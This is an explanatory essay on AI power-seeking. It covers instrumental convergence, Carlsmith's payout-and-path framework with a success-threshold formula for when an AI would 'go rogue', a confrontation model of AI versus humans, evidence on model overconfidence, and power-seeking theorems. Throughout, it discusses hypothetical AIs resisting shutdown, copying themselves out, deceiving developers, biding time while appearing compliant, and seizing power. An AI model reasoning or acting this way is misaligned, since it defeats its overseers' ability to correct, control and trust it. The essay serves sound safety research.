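# The power an AI could gain and the path to getting it

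## Why an AI with other goals might want power

In research on AI risk, power-seeking means an AI system trying to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Researchers worry about it mainly in AI agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) describes these roughly as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals. Companies have a commercial reason to build such agents, because a system that can carry out a complicated plan on its own can do work they would otherwise pay a person to do.

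An AI might seek power even if no one built it to value power for its own sake, because money, computers, freedom from interference and continued existence help with nearly any goal. Its choice would also depend on how difficult or dangerous it would be to get and keep that power, and on whether doing so would require acts it is averse to.

### Final and instrumental goals

A woman takes a second job to pay for piano lessons. If she wants to play the piano for its own sake, then playing is a *final goal*. The wages and the lessons are *instrumental goals*, which she wants because they help her reach another goal. If she no longer wanted to play, she would have no reason to work the extra shifts, unless she had come to like the job.

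The standard AI example is a robot whose only final goal is to play good chess. Its programmers wrote nothing into it about survival, but it can't play chess while it is switched off. If it can foresee this and plan around it, staying on becomes one of its instrumental goals. Saying that the robot "wants" to stay on means only that it favours plans in which it stays on, whether or not it feels anything.

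### The instrumental convergence thesis

The chess robot comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who first stated the idea in full. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He said such systems will try to understand and improve themselves, make their goals explicit and protect them from modification, keep themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He was more dramatic in his conference talk on the paper, where he said that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess.

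Omohundro later reduced each drive to a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). For example, if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources mean better chess, then the system should try to get more resources. The paper has similar sentences for avoiding shutdown, resisting changes to the goal, making copies and improving the algorithms. Omohundro thinks the reasoning holds for anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees and insect hives. He allows exceptions for what he calls perverse goals, such as turning oneself off.

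The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) proposes the *instrumental convergence thesis*: several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and so are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom disliked calling these instrumental goals "drives", because the word suggests an urge that willpower may or may not resist. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for many people, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), disputes whether agents are likely to pursue something just because it would be useful to them, since he has plenty of use for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

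Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the decimals of pi. The orthogonality thesis therefore leaves an outsider with little idea of what such a machine's final goal would be. Instrumental convergence is supposed to help predict its behavior anyway, because one can say something about the machine's intermediate aims without knowing its final one.

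Four candidates for convergent goals turn up in nearly every discussion.

*Survival.* An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist. Tarsney repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This applies even if the agent places no value on its own existence. The agent also doesn't have to stay on a particular machine to survive, since software can move between computers or run as several copies.

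An agent has reason to keep its goals from being changed, because it judges the change by the goals it has now. In Omohundro's talk, an agent that loves books has to guard against a malicious arsonist who might give it the goal of burning them, which it would now consider a disaster. Bostrom considered keeping one's goals more fundamental for software agents than survival, though he listed cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own final goals. For example, it might adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let others verify the change, so that they would be willing to make deals with it.

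Resources such as space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. A machine that calculates pi, for example, can calculate more digits with more processors. Bostrom added that gathering more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to acquire them or turn them into something useful.

A chess-playing AI might want to improve itself because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. Bostrom divided self-improvement into cognitive enhancement and better technology, and noted that both have drawbacks an agent must weigh against the benefits. He gave the sea squirt as an example of an organism for which intelligence stopped being useful enough to maintain. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain.

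### Why these count as power

Tarsney observes that neither Omohundro's paper nor Bostrom's makes much explicit use of the concept of power. Later writers grouped the candidate goals under that heading. Tarsney reasons that an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it exists and none once it ceases to exist, and that resources, information and better thinking all add to what it can do. Alexander Turner and colleagues use a similar notion in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, while physical restraint leaves them with little because it makes most goals harder to pursue.

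Keeping one's goals is less obviously a form of power than the others, but it counts as one because an agent achieves its present goals mainly through its own later actions, and whoever can rewrite its goals controls those actions. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, accordingly uses "power" broadly, to include freedom, resources, survival, security, social influence, self-improvement and protection from modification.

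Under a definition this wide, a gain in power can be innocent. A chess robot gains power when it doubles the speed of its own search, and so does an office assistant that asks for a larger computing budget and gets it. The worry is about a narrower class of conduct, which Carlsmith calls "rogue". *Rogue behaviour* is seeking to gain or keep power in harmful ways that the AI's developers and users did not intend. His essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) lists examples: resisting correction or shutdown, intentionally misrepresenting its motives or capabilities, manipulating its own training, trying to escape from its operating environment, seeking resources without authorisation, and harming people to gain or keep power.

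The condition about intention excludes some alarming cases. An AI that attacks a government's computers because its owner built it to do so is not rogue in this sense. An AI also does not go rogue by accepting control that people voluntarily give it, although Carlsmith points out that this makes later rogue behaviour easier. For example, an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work is well placed to sabotage it.

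### Power wanted for its own sake

An AI might also come to want power for its own sake, as some people want far more money than they plan to spend. Carlsmith regards this as a real possibility but sets it aside because it needs a different argument. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many final goals give reason to seek the same means, so someone can argue from it without knowing the AI's final goal. To argue that an AI will value power in itself, they would have to explain how training would produce that particular final goal.

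Turner has sketched how training could lead an AI to seek power for itself. People will configure AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably, which will reinforce whatever behaviour gets tasks done. Many tasks involve seeking power of some kind, so training will repeatedly reward the AI for seeking it. Turner sees a decent chance that the circuits strengthened in this way will prioritise power for the AI itself, beyond what benefits the user. This last step is the least certain. An AI rewarded for obtaining a budget and finishing a project might come to value budgets, but it might as easily come to value finished projects or the user's approval. Telling which is more likely would require evidence about how training shapes goals.

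The writer Gwern, replying to Turner, doubted that there was any difference to explain. An agent that faces unpredictable tasks does well to keep some savings or buy a little spare computing capacity, much as people buy insurance, even when it cannot say what the reserve is for. And every agent at some point stops weighing reasons and acts. Gwern is right that a single act of stockpiling reveals little about the motive behind it, but the motive can still matter for what the agent does elsewhere. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this point by contrasting AIs that seek influence (or something closely tied to it, such as reward) as an end with AIs that seek it because long-term power would serve some other goal. The two kinds may act identically in training but differently once in use.

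An AI could also have both motives. Carlsmith remarks that people who value money in itself still make money partly to start businesses that will earn them more.

### Payout and path

Carlsmith argues that earlier discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own, were too vague. If power would help an AI achieve something it cares about, the AI has some motivation to get power, but that alone does not make going rogue rational. To judge whether it is, Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option, and he divides the case where the rogue option succeeds into two parts.

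The *payout* is the power the AI would expect to hold if its attempt succeeded, along with the circumstances in which it would have to use that power. The *path* is what the AI would expect to have to do to reach and secure the payout.

Both definitions assume that the attempt succeeds. The comparison accounts separately for the chance of failure and how bad failure would be, so neither should reduce the payout. The definitions use the word "expect" because a successful attempt can turn out in several ways. An AI may not know beforehand how much power it would end up with or how many people it would have to deceive, so it has to weigh each way of succeeding by its likelihood.

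Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who is considering stealing from her company by hacking into its payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of success. If she succeeds, she gets roughly $10 million but has to go on the run, leaving her normal life and moving to another country under a different identity. The payout is the $10 million, to use while living on the run. The path includes breaking into the system, lying and stealing. Her alternative is to keep doing her job.

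The hiding in this example is hard to classify. Carlsmith counts life on the run as part of the payout, because that is the situation in which she would spend the money, and $10 million may be worth much less to someone who can never go home. But his definition of the path includes whatever she must do to secure the money, and that covers some of the hiding, such as wiping the traces of the break-in, moving the funds out of reach, and crossing the border before anyone checks the accounts. A workable rule is to count what she must do to keep the money as part of the path and the kind of life she then has with it as part of the payout, without counting anything twice.

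Securing power is part of the path because power can be lost after it is gained. Carlsmith counts it as a failure if the company or the police catch the employee later, even though she was rich for a while. The same holds for an AI. Suppose a model considers copying itself to a server outside its developer's control, where it might be free to run unsupervised on whatever hardware it could find. It would first have to get past the developer's security. Once running, the copy would have to pay for its computing time or steal it, avoid drawing attention, and deal with anyone who found it and tried to shut it down. A model that could escape might not be able to do the rest.

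In the first version of his framework, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith called the division "somewhat janky" and invited readers who disliked it to merge the two parts into a single attitude towards the worlds in which the AI succeeds. He kept them apart because an AI might have something like a moral prohibition on the acts themselves, as a person may want the money in a bank and still refuse to steal it. The division also applies to an AI that wants power for its own sake, which values power for a different reason but would have to take the same path to get it.

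How useful power would be to an AI is a separate question from what the AI would have to do to get it. Someone who confuses the two can conclude that an AI has reason to seize power just because power would help it, without considering what the seizure would involve. They can also see an AI pass up a risky or repugnant opportunity to gain power and wrongly conclude that it has no use for the power.

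## Comparing the best way to seize power with the best alternative

Carlsmith compares an AI's *best rogue option*, the plan it likes most among those that involve rogue behaviour, with its *best non-rogue option*, the plan it likes most among the rest. This comparison makes sense only for an AI that chooses actions by considering their consequences, so he starts with some preconditions.

### What has to hold before the comparison applies

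The AI must be able to search through plans, choose one by some criteria and carry it out. Its behaviour must also result from this planning. A language model can write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by comparing their predicted consequences with those of alternatives. People can plan too, but they often act without doing so.

The AI also needs to be coherent enough to finish what it starts. Carlsmith gives the human example of someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. An AI would fail in the same way if it began copying itself to an outside server but went back to its bug reports before finishing.

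*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure something close to this by splitting a model's error into bias squared and variance. On a multiple-choice test, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently among the options. A model whose errors are mostly bias consistently pursues the wrong objective, while one whose errors are mostly variance fails in ways that resemble industrial accidents. In a synthetic test environment, variance came to dominate as the models grew larger. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable model with a wrong goal will pursue it steadily. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could finish a rogue plan, because the paper measures variance as a share of the total error. A model that makes random mistakes on 5% of its steps has errors that are entirely variance, but it will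 still complete more long plans than a model that makes mistakes on 40% of its steps, with half of those mistakes systematic.

Going rogue also has to be among the plans the AI considers, which requires it to know enough about the world to see how it could gain power and what power would do for it. Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why an AI might never consider such a plan. The first is that the AI would reject the plan at once if it came up, just as someone sent out for coffee would reject taking over the world to make sure of getting it. The second is that the AI overlooks a plan that would serve it very well, just as a sociopath who feels no guilt might never think of robbing his elderly neighbour. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on the second, because people would then be safe only as long as a very intelligent AI kept making a mistake by its own standards.

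At least part of the AI's motivation must concern what happens in the world, though this part doesn't have to be a final goal. Carlsmith imagines an AI that only wants to act in ways a hypothetical judge would approve of. The judge's approval is not an event in the world, but if the judge would want the AI to bring about some result, power can help the AI do so.

Finally, the AI must care about a long enough period to both gain the power and use it. Suppose an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task and cares about nothing after that. Hacking into more computers might help, but the ten minutes could be over before the AI had broken in, let alone run anything on them. How long the period must be depends on the kind of power and how quickly the AI can get it. Ten minutes might be enough to claim some idle processors on a machine the AI already controls, but would be far too short to take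 over a company.

Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that meet most of these conditions, because a good AI employee would have to plan, follow through and care about results. He is less sure about the time horizon. He sees no strong commercial case for an AI that tries to make as much money as possible over all time, but people do want help growing a company over five years or managing a pension. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for example if an AI trained to be harmless came to care about minimising harm in the distant future. In early 2025 he thought existing agents already planned, followed through and cared about outcomes, at least in weak forms. He was less sure whether they considered rogue plans or looked far enough ahead.

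### The two options and the five factors

An AI can meet every precondition and still have no good reason to go rogue. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith gives the example of someone who cares only about spending the next week with their family and making a single paperclip. If they ruled the world, they could keep checking that the paperclip existed. But taking over would mean leaving their family for a month of hacking and construction. Staying home and being slightly less sure about the paperclip is easily the better choice, even if they have no moral objection to taking over.

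Whether going rogue is worthwhile for an AI depends on everything it cares about, so Carlsmith separates the AI's attitudes to the different parts of the choice. The employee considering hacking into her company's payment system illustrates each attitude.

*Satisfaction* is how good the AI finds its best non-rogue option. For the employee, this is roughly how much she likes her job and salary.

*Ambition* is how much the AI values the payout, leaving aside the steps needed to get it. The employee would have to value having $10 million while living abroad under a false name.

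*Inhibition* is how much the AI dislikes the acts on the path to power, even if they would succeed. The employee may not want to lie or steal. Carlsmith chose the word because he was mainly interested in rules against such acts, but he notes that the employee might also be put off because the theft sounds stressful and like a lot of work.

*Failure aversion* is how bad the AI finds a failed attempt. Some failures are much worse than others. If the employee can't get into the payment system and nobody notices, she loses very little, but an arrest could ruin her. Her failure aversion has to account for both, weighted by how likely each is.

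The remaining factor is the *probability of success*, as the AI itself estimates it. The employee puts hers at about 50%.

Carlsmith's 2024 version dealt with attempts to take over the world, although he said that readers could substitute milder kinds of power-seeking. He called the best non-rogue option the "best benign alternative", and assumed that the AI reasons roughly by expected value and has a fairly accurate idea of its chances. His 2025 version covers rogue behaviour in general. He no longer assumes that the AI is a strict expected-value reasoner with consistent preferences, only that it considers how likely different results are and gives more weight to the likelier ones.

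### A formula for the comparison

Carlsmith sets out the comparison in words and diagrams. The formula below, which is not his, expresses his scheme for an AI that reasons by expected value. Such an AI multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products.

Let N be the value the AI places on its best non-rogue option, A the value of the payout, I its dislike of the path, F the value of failing, and p the probability of success. A successful attempt is worth A − I to the AI, and a failed one is worth F. Going rogue therefore pays when

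p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > N

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(A − I − F) > N − F. As long as the AI prefers success to failure, A − I is greater than F, and dividing both sides by A − I − F gives the *success threshold*:

p > (N − F) / (A − I − F)

Below this probability, the AI does better with its best non-rogue option. Suppose N is 60 and A is 100. The threshold then depends on the path and on failure as follows.

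| Dislike of the path (I) | Value of failing (F) | Value of succeeding (A − I) | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 60% |
| 30 | 0 | 70 | about 86% |
| 45 | 0 | 55 | out of reach |
| 0 | −40 | 100 | about 71% |

The threshold depends only on where the best non-rogue option lies between failing and succeeding. Doubling all the numbers doesn't change the threshold, and neither does adding 10 to each of N, A and F. In the first row, the best non-rogue option is 60% of the way from failing to succeeding, so the AI needs a 60% chance of success.

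In the third row, even certain success would be worth only 55 to the AI, less than the 60 it can have without going rogue, so no improvement in its chances would change its decision. Failure aversion can't have this effect by itself, because it matters less as the AI becomes more certain of success. If failing were worth −1,000, the threshold in the first row would rise to about 96%, but an AI that was 99% sure of success would still go ahead. A dislike of the path matters just as much however likely success is.

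At the other extreme, if an AI considers failure no worse than its best non-rogue option, its threshold is zero, and any chance of success is enough. An AI might come close to this position if it expected its developer to delete it the next day whatever it did.

The formula follows Carlsmith's definition of inhibition and subtracts I only when the attempt succeeds. But an AI can also do things it dislikes in an attempt that fails, just as an employee can lie to her colleagues and still not get the money. F therefore has to include the AI's dislike of whatever it did before it failed. If the attempt in the second row can fail only at the very end, after the AI has done everything it dislikes, F is −30 instead of 0, and the threshold rises from about 86% to 90%.

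Each threshold also applies to only one plan. Suppose the AI in the second row has an 80% chance of success, which is below the threshold for its plan. It may have another plan with the same chance of success, a smaller payout of 80 and no acts that it dislikes. The threshold for that plan is 75%, so the AI goes rogue. We can conclude that an AI has no reason to go rogue only after checking its best rogue option, and making one plan less attractive may just make a different plan the best one.

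### Patience and the option of waiting

The formula treats the decision as a single choice. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a similar decision over time. The agent earns one unit of reward for each step it keeps running, and at every step humans have a fixed chance of shutting it down permanently. If the agent instead "confronts" them, it takes a one-off penalty and loses that step's reward, but can never be shut down afterward.

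How much the agent cares about the future depends on its discount factor, γ. A reward one step away is worth γ times as much to it as the same reward now. If s is the chance of shutdown at each step and C is the cost of confrontation, the two choices are worth

cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

confronting: γ / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50.25 steps of reward, and confronting the humans is worth 99 minus the reward the agent loses in the confrontation. The agent confronts them if that loss is less than about 48.75 steps of reward.

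In this model, Carlsmith's time-horizon precondition is a matter of degree. If confrontation carries no penalty and the chance of shutdown is still 1%, the agent confronts the humans only if its discount factor is above about 0.91. A less patient agent prefers this step's reward to a lower risk of shutdown later.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. This sets p to 1 in the earlier formula, so F drops out and the AI only has to compare A − I with N. Without this assumption, if I = 0 and a failed attempt ends in shutdown, worth 0, the patient agent in the example needs a chance of success of at least 50.25/99, or about 51%. Saklakov concludes that without strong alignment or institutional measures, a capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans by default, but this doesn't follow for an AI that might well lose.

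The agent in this model confronts the humans immediately or never, because its circumstances don't change. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis becomes more complicated if waiting could reduce the agent's losses from confrontation or raise its chance of success. The same problem arises when an AI chooses between two options. An AI with a threshold of 60% and a 70% chance of success has reason to act now. But if it expects a 90% chance next year, and nothing is likely to go wrong before then, waiting is worth 90 to it and acting now is worth only 70. It will wait, and while it waits it may behave just like an AI that never intends to go rogue. The formula can account for this by raising N to 90, since waiting is now the best non-rogue option. But most of N then consists of power the AI hopes to seize later, so "satisfaction" is a misleading name for it.

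It may also be hard to tell at the time whether a plan counts as rogue. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expected that people who tried to steer AIs towards harmless plans would get plans that looked harmless but still gave the AIs an advantage. For example, an AI could make itself indispensable to a company's security work without breaking any rule.

People will also respond to what they expect the AI to do. Saklakov treats this as a game in which the humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would lose by fighting, both sides can keep trusting each other. If it would lose nothing, the humans do better to shut it down before it acts, and an AI that expects this has even more reason to fight. The value of the AI's best non-rogue option therefore depends partly on what people believe about its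 other options. Saklakov assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, which is a strong assumption because developers have trouble determining their models' goals.

### Whether an AI would reason this way

Expected-value reasoning is a common assumption in research on AI risk. Tarsney adopts it for his formal results but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". Its defenders argue that an agent that reasons in any other way can make a series of choices that leaves it certain to lose, and that training will remove habits that lead to such losses. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument. An AI could also have an absolute rule against killing people that no payout could outweigh. The formula can represent such a rule only by making I infinite.

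Some evidence suggests that language models weigh their chances of success in ordinary work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models whether to take on tasks when failure carried a penalty. All the models made roughly rational decisions, given their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed. This supports Carlsmith's assumption that an AI will give more weight to more likely results. But the models were deciding whether to attempt a task, not whether to break a rule to gain something, so we can infer little from the experiment about how they would treat a path they disliked.

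The split between payout and path is less of a problem for the formula than Carlsmith's word "janky" might suggest, because only the difference A − I affects the threshold. An AI that values the payout at 100 and dislikes the path by 30 has the same threshold, about 86%, as an AI that values the payout at 70 and doesn't mind the path at all. Their thresholds can differ once the path changes. If someone leaves a password lying around and neither AI has to deceive anyone to get in, the threshold of the AI that disliked the deception could fall to 60%, while the other's would stay at 86% unless the password also made its payout larger.

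The split works less well when an AI's attitudes depend on the choice as a whole. In Carlsmith's example, a person turns down an option because choosing it over the alternative would be greedy. The person may have nothing against the option itself, so it is unclear whether this lowers A or raises I. A rule can also apply to more than one part of the choice. An AI that objects to manipulating people might be unable to use the power it had seized without manipulating them further, so the rule would also reduce the value of the payout. Carlsmith accepts that his scheme doesn't capture all such cases naturally, in exchange for keeping it simple.

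He also assumes that the AI chooses rationally by its own standards, though he allows that AIs, like people, can behave irrationally. An AI might go rogue by mistake when it had every reason not to. Instrumental convergence would not explain such an attempt, because it gives a reason to expect power-seeking only from AIs for which it makes sense.

### Overconfident AIs

The p in the formula is the AI's own estimate of its chances of success. This estimate determines whether the AI makes an attempt, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on its actual chances. In 2024 Carlsmith assumed that the two would be fairly close, but they often aren't on the tasks researchers have used to test AI agents.

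*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports the largest gap. After working on a set of tasks, a Gemini model estimated that it had succeeded at 77% of them, but it had succeeded at only 22%. If an AI with a threshold of 60% overestimated its chance of seizing power by as much, it would make the attempt, even though by its own values the attempt was worth only 22 and behaving well was worth 60.

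An AI deciding whether to go rogue would have to estimate its chances of success before it began. *Blind Spots* (2026) tests estimates of this kind by giving models only the description of a command-line task and asking how likely they are to solve it. All the models were overconfident. On the easier of two benchmarks, the gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. If this pattern continued on still harder tasks, an AI might be especially overconfident about something as difficult as seizing power, though that is a long way to extrapolate from command-line tasks.

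Experience doesn't reliably correct overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. When models saw their own earlier failures, some lowered their estimates of success and made much better decisions, while others did not. An AI that tried to escape from its developer might not get to learn from failure, because the developer could retrain it or switch it off after the first failed attempt.

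Models can also be too cautious. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes models that answer when they should admit they don't know, and models that call on outside tools for trivial tasks. An AI that underestimated its chances of seizing power would pass up attempts that would have worked. An observer could mistake it for an AI that was content with its situation or unwilling to do what the attempt required.

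Overconfidence would lead to more rogue attempts than the formula predicts from the AI's real chances, and more of them would fail. Early failures could warn developers while they were still able to stop the AI, though a failed attempt can also do serious damage. Developers have good reason to make agents better at judging their chances of success, since agents that can identify tasks they can't do are more useful. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports that agents' estimates tended to be most accurate when they were asked to look for bugs in finished work, though the agents were still overconfident. Better judgment would also make an AI that wanted to seize power less likely to try too early.

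## How useful power is when the AI's goal is unknown

Working out a particular AI's success threshold requires knowing what that AI wants. Arguments for instrumental convergence are meant to work without this knowledge. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make these arguments precise by asking what an agent with random goals would do. They have learned more about how useful power is than about whether an agent would seek it.

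### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis contains two claims, which Thorstad names separately. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit*, which Bostrom infers from Goal Realization, is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

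Thorstad's bank robbery example shows why Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. He would refuse to rob a bank because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples, but he would not abandon them for a robbery, however much he gained. He supposes that he would get away with it, so inhibition stops him rather than the risk of failure.

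The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), draws the same distinction with a milder example. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Gallow warns that "the AI will be incentivised to get power" can mean either that power would be useful to the AI or that pursuing power would be rational for it. People often argue for the first claim and then reason as if they had established the second.

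Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks than a person in getting the same resources, and so would be more willing to accept them. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good reply when the drawback is an act the agent dislikes. It is weaker when the drawback is time or the risk of failure, because a more capable agent may need less time and fail less often whatever it wants.

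Even Goal Pursuit would not show that AIs are likely to take over, because an agent can pursue power in small amounts. Thorstad gives the example of hoping to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people would seek power at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. He thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it. An argument for catastrophe therefore needs *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, his name for the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

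Adding that the agents will be misaligned, in the sense of having goals people would not want them to have, is not enough to show that they would disempower people. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in that sense. Thorstad suggests two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. The AI might see far too little wrong with disempowering people (very low inhibition, in the terms of the earlier formula), or it might value some other goal so highly that the progress it could make outweighed the harm (very high ambition).

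### Turner's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument about agents with unknown goals is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of *states*. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and receives the reward for its current state. A *reward function* assigns a reward to each state and represents the agent's goal. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by γ.

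In the paper's main example, the agent starts with three options: a shutdown state, a room on the left, and a room on the right. It can't leave any of them once it enters. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of these two states or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent has to leave the upper state right after entering it.

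Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal policy would do from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent's choices from s onward can't affect it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

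Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in the shutdown state gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of two states, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In the left-hand room, a very patient agent's power is only 7/12 because it can be in the upper state at most every other step.

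These numbers depend on how likely each reward function is. If shutdown were the only state with any reward, it would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its *relabellings*, which assign the same rewards to different states.

Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3, each of the two further states on the left at 2, each of the two on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. But there are 30 ways to distribute those five rewards over the same five states. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, going right is best in 12 of them, going left in 9, and shutting down in 6. The other 3 are ties.

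The general proof pairs reward functions. The right-hand room offers equivalents of all the left-hand room's options, plus one more. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the corresponding states makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right, so those favouring the left can never be in the majority. In this sense, Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

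A more general theorem covers agents that care only about long-run average reward, and it applies to many standard test environments. Such agents tend to go where more long-run outcomes are possible. Shutdown is a single outcome with no way out, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In one example, a ghost will kill Pac-Man if he goes left, while thousands of other long-run outcomes are possible if he goes another way. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's usual scoring.

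Others have proved similar results under different assumptions. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the world as separate regions and proves that an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about if they help it elsewhere and at least replace the resources used to take them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the original theorem to agents that learn and don't act optimally. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a further extension to learned goals, under assumptions about which goals are compatible with training, but leaves open whether today's trained systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

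### What the theorem leaves out

In the two-room example, the agent gains power by walking through a door. Nobody tries to stop it, the move can't fail, and the agent doesn't have to lie to anyone. In Carlsmith's framework, the example compares the value of outcomes and includes almost no path to power.

The model can represent some costs along the way by giving a low reward to states the agent passes through. But these costs don't affect the results about long-run average reward, because a finite number of bad steps doesn't change an infinite average. An agent that maximizes this average would go through a thousand years of anything it disliked to reach a slightly better place to settle. Turner and colleagues warn that their theorem about long-run average reward describes where agents tend to end up, not which actions they take to get there.

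An agent can also do worse by choosing the more powerful position. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state lets the agent settle everywhere the less powerful one does. But moving there is optimal for only a third of the random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. A position can be better on average across goals because it is much better for a minority of them.

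The definition also assumes that the agent knows how to use its position. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery. Anyone could pick the winning ticket, but we wouldn't normally call that a power to win, because the buyer can't work out which ticket to pick. They also describe a world in which going right leads to more possible endings than going left, but two of the endings on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those actions, so it has more usable power on the left. The standard definition would also count an AI as having power over a data centre if it were one command away from controlling it, even if the AI had no way to work out the command.

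The model contains no people for the agent to take power from. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Power as a larger choice of lotteries

Tarsney was responding partly to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He wanted to show, without assuming that agents collect rewards step by step, that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal.

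Tarsney uses *decision trees*, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or something happens by chance, and end in final outcomes. A strategy tells the agent what to do at every choice it might face. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and he calls the resulting list of probabilities a *lottery*. At any point in the tree, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries. Roughly, it has more power when this set is larger.

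Suppose an AI can make either company A or company B win a contract, and later gains the ability to make company C win as well. It can still do everything it could do before, so its old set of lotteries is part of the new one. Tarsney calls this kind of increase *inclusion*. An AI that likes C best is better off, while one that likes A or B best is no better or worse off.

Suppose instead that the AI can give each company any chance between 20% and 60%, as long as the chances add up to 100%. With more computing power, it could give each company any chance between 10% and 80%. The old set of options now lies inside the new one with room on every side, which Tarsney calls *interiority*. The AI can now do more for whichever company it favours.

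Tarsney represents an agent with unknown goals by giving it a random utility function. Every assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in any other order, and the only assignments ruled out are those that make the agent indifferent between all the outcomes. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that is more powerful by inclusion, and that it will almost certainly choose one that is more powerful by interiority.

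This gives some support to the usual list of convergent goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. If it survived, it could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival never leaves it with fewer. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries either, because the agent can ignore it. More money or computing power may expand the set in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this takes a good deal of idealisation.

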